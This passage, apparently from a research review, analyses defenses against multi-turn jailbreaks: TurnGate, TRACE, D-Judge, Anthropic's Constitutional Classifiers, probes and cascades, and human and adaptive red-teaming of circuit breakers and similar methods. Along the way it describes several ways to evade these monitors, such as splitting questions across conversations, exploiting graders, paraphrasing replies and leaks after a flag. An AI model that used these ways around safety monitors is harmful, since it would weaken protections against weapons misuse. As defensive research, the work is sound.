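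These labels depend on a goal the monitor is not given. A chemistry student and an attacker could have the same conversation word for word, and the labels would be "block" for one and "pass" for the other. In those cases TurnGate can only learn the average label. The evaluator that decides when information is "sufficient" can also be wrong, which would shift the labels by a turn or more.

Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate substantially outperforms earlier defenses with low over-refusal, and that these results carry over to other subjects, attackers and target models. Wei and colleagues' retrained versions ranked a harmful turn above a harmless one about 81% of the time. That is still a lot of mistakes, even though the harmless conversations were chosen to be hard to tell apart from attacks.

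TurnGate needs one pass through a small model per turn, which is much less compute than THRD uses. Its bigger drawback is that it has to wait for the whole reply, so a chatbot could no longer show its answer word by word.

The researchers also ran TurnGate live against attackers that adjusted their questions to the replies, which is a harder test than replaying recorded conversations. However, a block ended the conversation, so an attacker could not rephrase within it. The threat model describes an attacker who hides a goal across harmless-looking questions, and does not mention one who studies the monitor. The most obvious response for such an attacker would be to split the questions between two conversations so that neither reaches its closure turn.

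### TRACE: reasoning about intent before replying

Some monitors advise the chat model instead of blocking the conversation, since blocking is a crude response when the conversation is ambiguous. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a separate moderator on human-labeled conversations to alert the chat model to hidden malicious intent, and reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that normally stays silent but can send the model feedback to use in its next reply. TrajSafe learned when to step in partly through reinforcement learning, because stepping in too often makes the assistant less useful.

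Miah and colleagues' *TRACE*, unrelated to the single-turn training method of the same name, uses the chat model itself as the detector. Before each reply, the model writes an analysis in a fixed format. It lists signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as gradual escalation, claims of authority, or splitting a task into harmless pieces. It then makes the best case that the user means no harm and the best case that the user is an attacker, and rates each from 1 to 10. Arguing both sides is meant to keep the model from settling on a verdict early and then justifying it. The model then scores the conversation from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 leads to a full answer, 3 to a limited one, and 4 or 5 to a refusal.

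Miah and colleagues collected 4,000 attack conversations for training from five automated methods, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, along with 2,400 ordinary conversations. They added 600 conversations in which the user moves gradually toward a question that sounds dangerous but is harmless, so that escalation alone would not trigger a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the model analysis for every turn.

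Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned to imitate these examples and was then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward penalized underestimating the risk by one point twice as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount, and it penalized errors of two points or more most heavily. A separate small model checked that the reply matched the correct action. Helpful answers that were too short earned less, which discouraged the model from passing this check with a few empty words.

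A weakness of the first training stage is that some examples may contain partly harmful replies from the middle of successful attacks. The researchers replaced an attacked model's reply with a refusal when the correct action was to decline, but kept it when the correct action was to answer cautiously. The reinforcement stage penalizes borderline replies in these cases, which may correct any habit the model learned from those examples.

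On 120 requests that had not appeared in training, the seven attacks succeeded against TRACE 14.5% of the time on average. TRACE had the lowest attack success rate on six of the seven, and successful attacks took more effort. It complied with 93.3% of requests on tests of over-refusal, so it refused about one in fifteen borderline but harmless requests.

Five of the seven attacks supplied the training conversations, and models trained on multi-turn data have so far done best against attacks they trained on. The average alone does not show whether the same is true here. For example, if the five familiar attacks averaged 10%, the two unfamiliar ones would average about 26%. All the attack programs could react to TRACE's replies, but none was built around its list of cues or scoring rules.

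The list of cues is public, so an adaptive attacker could avoid the obvious ones or supply evidence for the innocent interpretation. A company would also have to hide the written analysis, because an attacker who could read it would learn which message had raised the score. Every reply has to wait until the model finishes writing the analysis.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) interferes with the judge model whose scores guide programs like X-Teaming, rather than trying to detect harmful intent. A second model between the chatbot and the user rewords each reply so that it keeps its meaning but looks more harmful to a judge. A separate check compares each rewrite with the original and discards it if the meaning has changed.

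X-Teaming moves on only when a reply's score, out of 5, is higher than every earlier one. Suppose the first reply deserves a 2 and the second a 3. If D-Judge's rewording raises the first score to 4, the second score appears to be a drop, and X-Teaming starts rewriting a message that was working. If the rewording raises a score to 5, X-Teaming stops and records a success, even though the reply was harmless.

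The defender does not know which judge an attacker will use, and judges differ a lot in how strictly they score. Gong and colleagues therefore trained the rewriter on pairs of replies with the same meaning, one of which Llama Guard rated as more likely to be unsafe. In tests on GPT-4o, D-Judge lowered the success rates of all seven attacks tried, five multi-turn and two single-turn. Rewording only the first reply substantially lowered X-Teaming's success, which supports their explanation of how the attack fails.

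D-Judge probably does very little against a person who reads the replies. The rewritten text is designed to mean the same as the original, so a human attacker can see whether the model has given useful information and choose the next message accordingly. If the model does give a harmful answer, D-Judge passes on the same information in different words. It protects only by making the model less likely to give such an answer, and that depends on the attacker trusting an automated score.

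Many attackers will use programs that score replies automatically because they are cheap to run on hundreds of requests, so D-Judge could still make large-scale attacks more expensive. But the attackers in these experiments scored the replies as they received them. An attacker who knew about the rewording could paraphrase each reply before scoring it, use a judge with stricter instructions, or read the transcripts of the conversations the program marked as successes. Paraphrasing is probably the most serious threat, since it takes only one more model call per reply and targets the wording, which is all that D-Judge changes.

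Gong and colleagues report that the rewording only slightly reduces performance on ordinary tasks, but those tests do not cover its effect on output filters. The rewriter learned to prefer text that Llama Guard rates as less safe. Many businesses run Llama Guard or similar classifiers on a chatbot's output, and these filters might start blocking harmless answers. The model's developer could run its own output filter before the rewriting step, but its customers' filters would still receive the reworded text.

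## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic paid people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers and told them how the system was designed, which the developers of most research detectors have not done. The first version withstood thousands of hours of attacks but blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 2026 version blocks 0.05% and adds about 1% to the computation used by the model it guards. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in it in about 198,000 attempts, which is too little evidence to establish that it is safer than its predecessors.

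The classifiers are separate from the chat model and target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reason in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice would need detailed help at many steps of a weapons project and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. The most successful attacker in their tests got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6% (0.6^10). With a universal jailbreak it would be close to 100%. The calculation exaggerates the protection because real attackers can retry a failed step or look elsewhere for the answer, but it explains why Anthropic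 worries less about an attack that works on only one question.

### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. In the chemical weapons example, permitted topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while restricted topics include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers found that listing permitted topics is essential for limiting over-refusal, probably because a classifier trained only on weapons questions could flag any mention of a chemical.

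A language model without refusal training then writes questions and replies on each topic, and another model discards any accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also prompt a model to invent new attacks, including long-context and multi-turn ones. Finally, they add harmless material, some of it from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what ordinary requests look like. Detection improved when they used more training data and more kinds of transformation.

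This process makes the defense quick to update, because a developer can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new examples, without collecting harmful conversations by hand. But the variety of the examples is limited by the models and researchers that produce them, so an attack unlike any of the examples could still get through.

### Stopping a reply partway through

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt before the chat model answers. The output classifier reads only the reply, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. This design lets a chatbot show its text as it writes, whereas TurnGate has to wait for a finished answer. Users keep whatever they received before the stop, so a late detection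 can still leak information.

Training such a classifier is awkward because each label describes a whole reply, while the classifier must judge from the beginning of one. Sharma and colleagues combined two estimates of the probability that a reply is harmful after T tokens:

p_T = (1 − ω) · σ(z_T) + ω · max σ(z_t), taken over all tokens t up to T

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, and σ converts a score into a probability. The first term uses only the latest token, and the second uses the highest probability so far. Using the highest probability matches how the system works, since it cannot resume a reply it has stopped. However, training on it corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make learning unstable. The researchers therefore started with ω at 0 and raised it gradually to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

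### What human attackers found in 2025

Anthropic ran the first test as a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers built from the same model, to answer ten questions about weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got it to answer all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

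The researchers listed the key facts that a model without safeguards gave in reply to each question, and a language model graded each answer by counting how many of those facts it contained. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model, and nine answered more than six at that standard. When the standard was the unguarded model's full detail, no report answered more than five.

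Participants tried role-play and gradually escalating conversations, among many other methods. None of the successful attacks used established universal jailbreaks such as many-shot jailbreaking. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording the question as a milder one or by producing very long answers that happened to mention many of the listed facts. An answer that earned half the available points may therefore have given much less than half the practical help.

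The researchers traced one reported, apparently universal jailbreak to a software error that had let up to 128 tokens reach the user after the output classifier flagged a reply. Attackers can exploit leaks from the classifier or the code around it, so testers have to attack the deployed product as well as the classifier.

The prototype refused 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which weakens the result considerably, since a system that refuses so much will stop many attacks without recognizing them. Sharma and colleagues then built a system that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons, with more permitted topics, new thresholds, and classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests, attack success fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with the new ones. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or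 about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes this increase as not statistically significant. The system required 23.7% more computation than running the model without classifiers.

These three figures are for a different system, which the bounty's participants never attacked. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, broader set of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the increase reported for chemical weapons.

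A sample of the participants' prompts gives some idea of what each part of the defense contributed. About 14% succeeded against Claude with only its refusal training, only slightly below the 16% for a model without such training. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The first two rates are low partly because attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even an unguarded model often gave answers the grader considered useless.

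Anthropic also held a public demo in February 2025, in which participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who took part spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favored attackers, because participants got immediate automatic feedback on whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

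### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Later testing found attacks that got past classifiers which examined inputs and outputs separately, though the attacks often made the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 and measured its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Losses this large offer some protection because they make the model less useful to an attacker, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

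Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, and as the chat model writes its reply, it reads the new tokens in batches, with the prompt and earlier text as context. The system stores its computations on text it has already processed, so it does not repeat them for every batch. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the existing input classifier was already good at the new task.

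They compared this with their own implementation of the older design. Both systems had a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Human attackers, or red-teamers, then tried to answer eight weapons questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack answered more than five of the eight with at least half the unguarded model's score. They divided the number of these by the number of queries that red-teamers had sent, in thousands:

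vulnerability rate = high-risk vulnerabilities ÷ (red-team queries ÷ 1,000)

Red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 queries, or 0.01871 per thousand queries. They found two in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, or 0.00885 per thousand. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the red-teamers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after an estimated 100 hours.

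The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model read the replies as well as the prompts. A company could afford this for a small group of customers, but Anthropic wanted to screen all traffic.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so examining all of them with an expensive classifier wastes most of the computation. A classifier cascade uses a small classifier on every exchange and a larger one only on those that the small one flags. If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and the small one flags a share f, the average cost is

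c₁ + f · c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and flagged about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Moving to a newer large classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and run more efficiently, had already cut compute by a factor of three, and the cascade cut it by roughly another factor of two.

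A cascade blocks a harmless conversation only if both classifiers flag it, so the small one can raise many false alarms without annoying users. But an attack succeeds if either classifier misses it. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection. This works well against known methods, but an attack that the small classifier doesn't flag never reaches the better one.

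Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.00878 per thousand queries, almost the same rate as for the single-exchange classifier. None of the five got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in a bounty, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, because other attackers may have more skill, better tools or more patience.

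### Using the model's own activations

The last step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the chat model's activations. The model has to compute these anyway to write its reply, so the probe reuses work that is already done. At token t it calculates

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

where ψ_t is the list of activations from all of the model's layers at that token. W contains one weight for each number in the list, and b is a constant. Training adjusts W and b until the probability p_t is high for harmful exchanges and low for others. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues give, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

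A plain probe did relatively badly, and two changes to its training helped. One was averaging the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores +20 by accident, that token alone would stop the reply, but the average of about −1.6 still indicates a harmless exchange. When the system runs, it uses a running average in which older scores gradually fade, because that requires storing only one number.

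The other change deals with the labels. A dangerous reply may open with several harmless sentences, and if training treats each of its tokens as harmful, the probe learns to distrust harmless openings. The researchers gave each position in the text its own weight in the training score:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), with the sum over all positions s

where z̄_t is the averaged score at position t, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If three positions in a harmful reply score −4, −4 and 2, the last gets about 99.5% of the weight. Training then pays little attention to the harmless opening. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on any position where the probe wrongly raised an alarm, so training corrects that mistake most strongly.

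The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all from people whose exchanges were not in the training data. When it used every layer, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the cascade's small classifier and almost as few as the large one. It also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The test was static, and the researchers cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so it does not cover the longest many-shot prompts.

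The probe and the large classifier also tended to make different mistakes, which makes them more useful together. In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the large classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −2, for example, the total is 0.75. A low classifier score can therefore offset a mildly high probe score, and a very high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that an attacker has managed to lower. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

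Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal state is harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since an old role-play prompt completely evaded the activation detector that Bosco and Srinivasan built for RWKV-6. An attacker who keeps the score from Anthropic's probe low also avoids the second classifier. The best evidence that this probe is harder to evade than the RWKV-6 detector is that people spent about 1,736 hours attacking the combined system and found one high-risk vulnerability.

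### How far the four systems can be compared

The table gives the researchers' results for each version. Cost is relative to the older design with separate input and output classifiers. The refusal rate is the share of real traffic that the system flagged.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
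| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined scores | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the most reliable result because it is large and easy to measure. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% that the 2025 classifiers added for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 needs more computation to run than Sonnet, so the same classifier would add a smaller percentage.

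The last version's refusal rate, 0.050%, is slightly higher than the rates of the two versions before it. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system, but the baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025 on a small sample, with a different set of rules. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% rate of the older design as Anthropic later deployed it. The rates also come from traffic to different models at different times, so small differences between them mean little.

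Some users can also be refused far more often than the average of one in 2,000 exchanges. If biology questions made up 1% of traffic and all the refusals fell on them, the system would refuse 5% of biology questions. The probe's extra false alarms on scientific requests suggest that refusals are uneven in this way, although the researchers do not report the refusal rate for scientists in real traffic.

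The fall in the vulnerability rate is much less certain, because the final figure is based on only one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. Under a Poisson model, the usual choice for counts of rare events, one observed event gives a rough 95% interval of 0.025 to 5.57 expected events, or about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The older system's rate, 0.01871, is inside that range. At that rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%.

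Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence that the change they share, reading the reply together with the prompt, reduces vulnerabilities. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in favor of the newer ones would arise by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. If red-teamers sent the final system 695,000 queries in a longer test and found only three or four vulnerabilities, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the improvement.

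These calculations assume that every query is an equal and independent attempt, but one person may send thousands of nearly identical prompts while another thinks for a day and sends ten. The researchers count only queries from accounts whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This excludes people who were using their free access for other purposes, but the remaining queries still represent different amounts of effort.

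The tests also differed in ways unrelated to the classifiers. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine the whole system's robustness. Beginning with the cascade, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes probably helped attackers. But the researchers also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged some reports, so the net effect is unclear.

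Discovery times are also hard to compare. The researchers report that the final system had the longest minimum time to find a vulnerability, at 30 hours. But the minimum over one vulnerability will usually be longer than the minimum over 13, even if each is equally hard to find. The average for the cascade was 33 hours, so by that measure the final system was no harder to break.

### What the classifiers leave uncovered

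All the test questions concerned weapons, so the results don't show how well the classifiers work against requests involving fraud, hate speech or self-harm. Anthropic applies the classifiers only to some models. In its February 2026 risk report, it lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 among the protected models but not the smaller Haiku 4.5, which it considered too limited to add much risk.

Like TurnGate, an exchange classifier judges one conversation at a time, so an attacker could spread ordinary-looking biology questions over several conversations. Anthropic thinks such questions are unlikely to help an attacker much, because it designed the classifiers to limit this tactic, but the report includes no measurement of this. The company had also reduced offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they end, because it had not found it actionable enough. By October 2026 it was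 planning a system to investigate patterns across many users, starting with cyberattacks.

Some users do not face the classifiers. The February report describes up to 10,000 exemptions for one life sciences company, a few hundred for other users, and a version for people with US security clearances. Anthropic exempts vetted users because a vaccine researcher, for example, may need the information that the classifiers block. A stolen account with an exemption would be as useful to an attacker as a universal jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap, from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which contractors' conversations ran without the biological classifiers for eleven months. Red-teaming would not reveal this gap, because red-teamers attack the system with the classifiers on.

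Anthropic's evidence from real use is fairly encouraging. As of February 2026, it knew of no highly effective universal jailbreak that had been publicly available at any point in more than six months. In 2025 it had expected one to be available on up to 10–20% of days. But Anthropic cannot count jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves, and it acknowledged that fixing those it found privately took longer than it had hoped.

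### Later models, cyberattacks and automated red-teaming

Anthropic continued to use the approach on later models. According to its public summary of its safety tests, it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. It also extended the design to cyberattacks. The security company NeuralTrust reports that a probe screens all traffic to Opus 5 and passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier. Claude Fable 5 responds differently to a flagged cyber request, by handing the conversation to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Users whose requests are flagged by mistake therefore still get an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

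Cybersecurity is harder for a classifier because the same request can be legitimate or criminal. Breaking into a company's network is legitimate if the company has given permission, but the text of a conversation cannot prove that it has. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to block penetration testing and similar work until it had better ways to identify trustworthy users. For Opus 5, it allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code but continued to block them in compiled programs, where such searches are more often part of an attack. It also offered an exemption to vetted security professionals. The low refusal rate for weapons questions is therefore weak evidence of how often the same design would refuse legitimate requests in other fields.

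Outside testers have also had more help than ordinary attackers. Anthropic gave government red-teamers direct access to classifier scores so that they could see which changes to an attack were working, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system it had built with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. It compared the system's best result with the best human submission on each of eight questions, for three generations of classifier. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

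Each comparison covers a single question, so the update does not show that the program found one strategy that answered all eight. Anthropic had not yet published the scores, and a program can beat the best human submission while still getting a fairly poor answer. The company also knows its own classifiers better than any outsider. Even so, the result weakens any safety claim that relies on how many hours people needed to find a vulnerability, because an attacker with a capable model could probably search much faster. Anthropic can use the same program to find vulnerabilities and train against them before it releases a new classifier, provided it can also fix them faster than it did in 2025.

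## Published defenses retested by human red-teamers and adaptive attacks

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, but most published defenses face a determined attacker only if other researchers choose to test them. Defenses have usually done badly in these retests. Circuit breakers, for example, are a training method that disrupts a model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text. In the original tests, unfamiliar single-prompt attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. People chatting with a model trained this way later got harmful answers to 51.7% of requests, and an automated attacker given a description of the defense succeeded on all of them.

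### Thirty minutes per person against four defenses

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defenses built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: circuit breakers, CYGNET, latent adversarial training and DERTA. CYGNET is a commercial product from Gray Swan AI that uses the same idea as circuit breakers. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal state during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. DERTA trains the model to refuse at any point in a reply instead of only at the beginning.

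The red-teamers worked only through a chat window and could not read the model's weights or output probabilities, edit its earlier replies, or dictate how a reply began. They could choose between three settings for the randomness of its output. Most had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, starting from scratch with a limit of 30 minutes per person. A reviewer checked every claimed success, and GPT-4o then discarded 6% to 12% of those the reviewers had approved, so the human success rates are probably a little low.

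For comparison, the researchers ran six published automated attacks, all of which send a single message. Two of them need access to the model's weights, which the red-teamers did not have. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, because the model is closed.

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human red-teamers | Average time per human success |
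|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The automated attacks poorly predicted how well the defenses would hold up against people. CYGNET had the best automated results, but the red-teamers broke it more often than they broke circuit breakers. DERTA was already weak against automated attacks on this benchmark.

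The average time per success excludes the time red-teamers spent on requests where they never succeeded. If each of those requests took one person the full 30 minutes, and we ignore second and third attempts, the red-teamers spent about 42 minutes per success on circuit breakers, 29 on CYGNET, 27 on latent adversarial training and 17 on DERTA. Circuit breakers therefore probably took the most time to beat, although the successful attacks on them were among the quickest.

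The study does not show whether the human attackers did better because they were human or because they could send more than one message. About 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, but Li and colleagues did not limit any of the attackers to a single message. They also did not report how often the same people succeeded against the undefended model, so the table does not show how much protection each defense added.

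Li and colleagues also tested RMU, a method that tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The red-teamers spent 240 hours on 43 questions and succeeded 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined. Their success rate was still lower than against any of the defenses on HarmBench. The red-teamers lacked expertise in the subject, which the researchers suspect attackers need to recover highly technical knowledge.

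Nobody measured over-refusal, but the red-teamers described their experience in a survey. One said the circuit-breaker model also failed on legitimate requests about sensitive topics, and another said a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. These comments are anecdotal, but XSTest and similar benchmarks would not reveal the second problem because they consist of single questions.

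Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. The success rates imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone, but the researchers removed many conversations on sensitive subjects such as biosecurity. They also removed all of the model's replies, so the dataset suits detectors that read only the user's messages, like the one Sheta and colleagues tested on it. Testing an exchange classifier on it requires generating new replies first.

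### Why circuit breakers can fail in conversation

Circuit-breaker training compares two copies of a model, the original and the one in training. For each harmful example, it minimizes

loss = max(0, cos(h_original, h_trained))

where h_original and h_trained are the internal states of the two copies as they process the harmful reply. At the start of training the copies are identical, so the cosine similarity is 1. Training pushes it toward 0, where the new state is unrelated to the old one and the model can no longer continue the harmful text coherently. Another part of the training keeps the model's state unchanged on examples it should still handle normally. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, leaving refusals out of these examples made the model harder to attack but less capable.

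All of this depends on the model's state during an attack resembling its state on the harmful training examples. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in conversation in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They first ran Crescendo 20 times on each of ten harmful requests, with up to ten turns per conversation. It succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. The effect varied widely between requests, with success falling from 55.6% to 7.1% on one weapons request and rising from 52.9% to 62.5% on another.

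To find out why, they trained small classifiers on the internal states of both models as the models processed 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges of one prompt and one reply. The classifiers labeled each token of a reply as harmful or harmless, and were at least 99.7% accurate on single exchanges held out from training.

The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations they had conducted by hand. They kept each final harmful reply word for word and changed only the text before it, from the last user message alone up to the whole conversation. The more of the conversation they included, the fewer tokens of the reply the classifiers labeled harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came when they added one earlier exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a plain harmful request, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose substantially.

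This plausibly explains why circuit breakers failed. No single message contains an explicit harmful request, so the model's state stays close to its state in harmless exchanges, and the disruption it learned in training never starts. The early drop also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that a successful attack usually needs only its last few messages.

The content of a conversation seems to matter more than its division into turns. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message, the classifiers' results were nearly identical. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised the share of harmful tokens in some conversations. In others the share barely changed, so the user's messages probably had most of the effect there.

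The evidence is limited to five conversations, one attack and two versions of one model. The classifiers were trained only on single exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may be detecting some other difference between those exchanges and long conversations instead of the model's representation of harm.

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 under Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. They measured each model's state at the end of the user's message, before any reply, and computed directions that separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. The separation generally improved as the conversations progressed, most clearly with Crescendo and ActorAttack. These directions aligned only weakly with the direction that distinguished failed attacks from successful ones, which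 they used as a rough measure of refusal.

According to Husieva and Alvarez, the model's internal signal of harm grows during the attack but does little to trigger a refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about role-play. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the model's internal state looks harmless, which is compatible with this account because the two studies used different methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied classifiers trained on single exchanges to the reply, while Husieva and Alvarez applied directions computed from whole conversations to the user's message. Classifiers trained on single exchanges could easily miss a signal that takes a different form in conversation.

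A developer could therefore train a probe on conversations and use it to stop replies when the model itself fails to refuse. But Husieva and Alvarez found that directions computed from one attack usually worked best on that attack, and those involving X-Teaming transferred least well. Training data from one multi-turn attack had the same problem. Husieva and Alvarez did not build or test a defense. Some of the separation may also reflect the attacking program's writing style or the more explicit wording of its later messages.

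### Twelve defenses against attackers who know how they work

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses. Neither Crescendo nor the attacks by Li's red-teamers had been designed around a particular defense. Nasr's team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

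The researchers used three kinds of automated attack and a public contest. One automated attacker received the methods section of the defense's paper and made up to 160 attempts per test case, seeing the system's output and a score after each. Another tried up to 800 times per case, and against detectors it also received their confidence scores. A third required access to the model's weights, and they used it against only one defense. The contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the organizers did not tell participants that defenses might be in place. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

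Only two of the 12 defenses target jailbreaks. One of them, RPO, adds text to the prompt, which its developers optimized against known attacks to prevent harmful replies. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded against it on 96% and 98% of requests. This is the closest anyone has come to an adaptive test of the appended warnings and refusal examples that did well against fixed many-shot attacks. Those defenses have different wording and may be harder to beat, but the RPO result is a good reason not to trust their low attack success rates until someone tests them with adaptive attacks.

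The automated attack succeeded on every request against the other defense, circuit breakers. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, had already reached a 100% success rate by changing the numbers that represent the input inside the model. The table compares the published tests of this defense.

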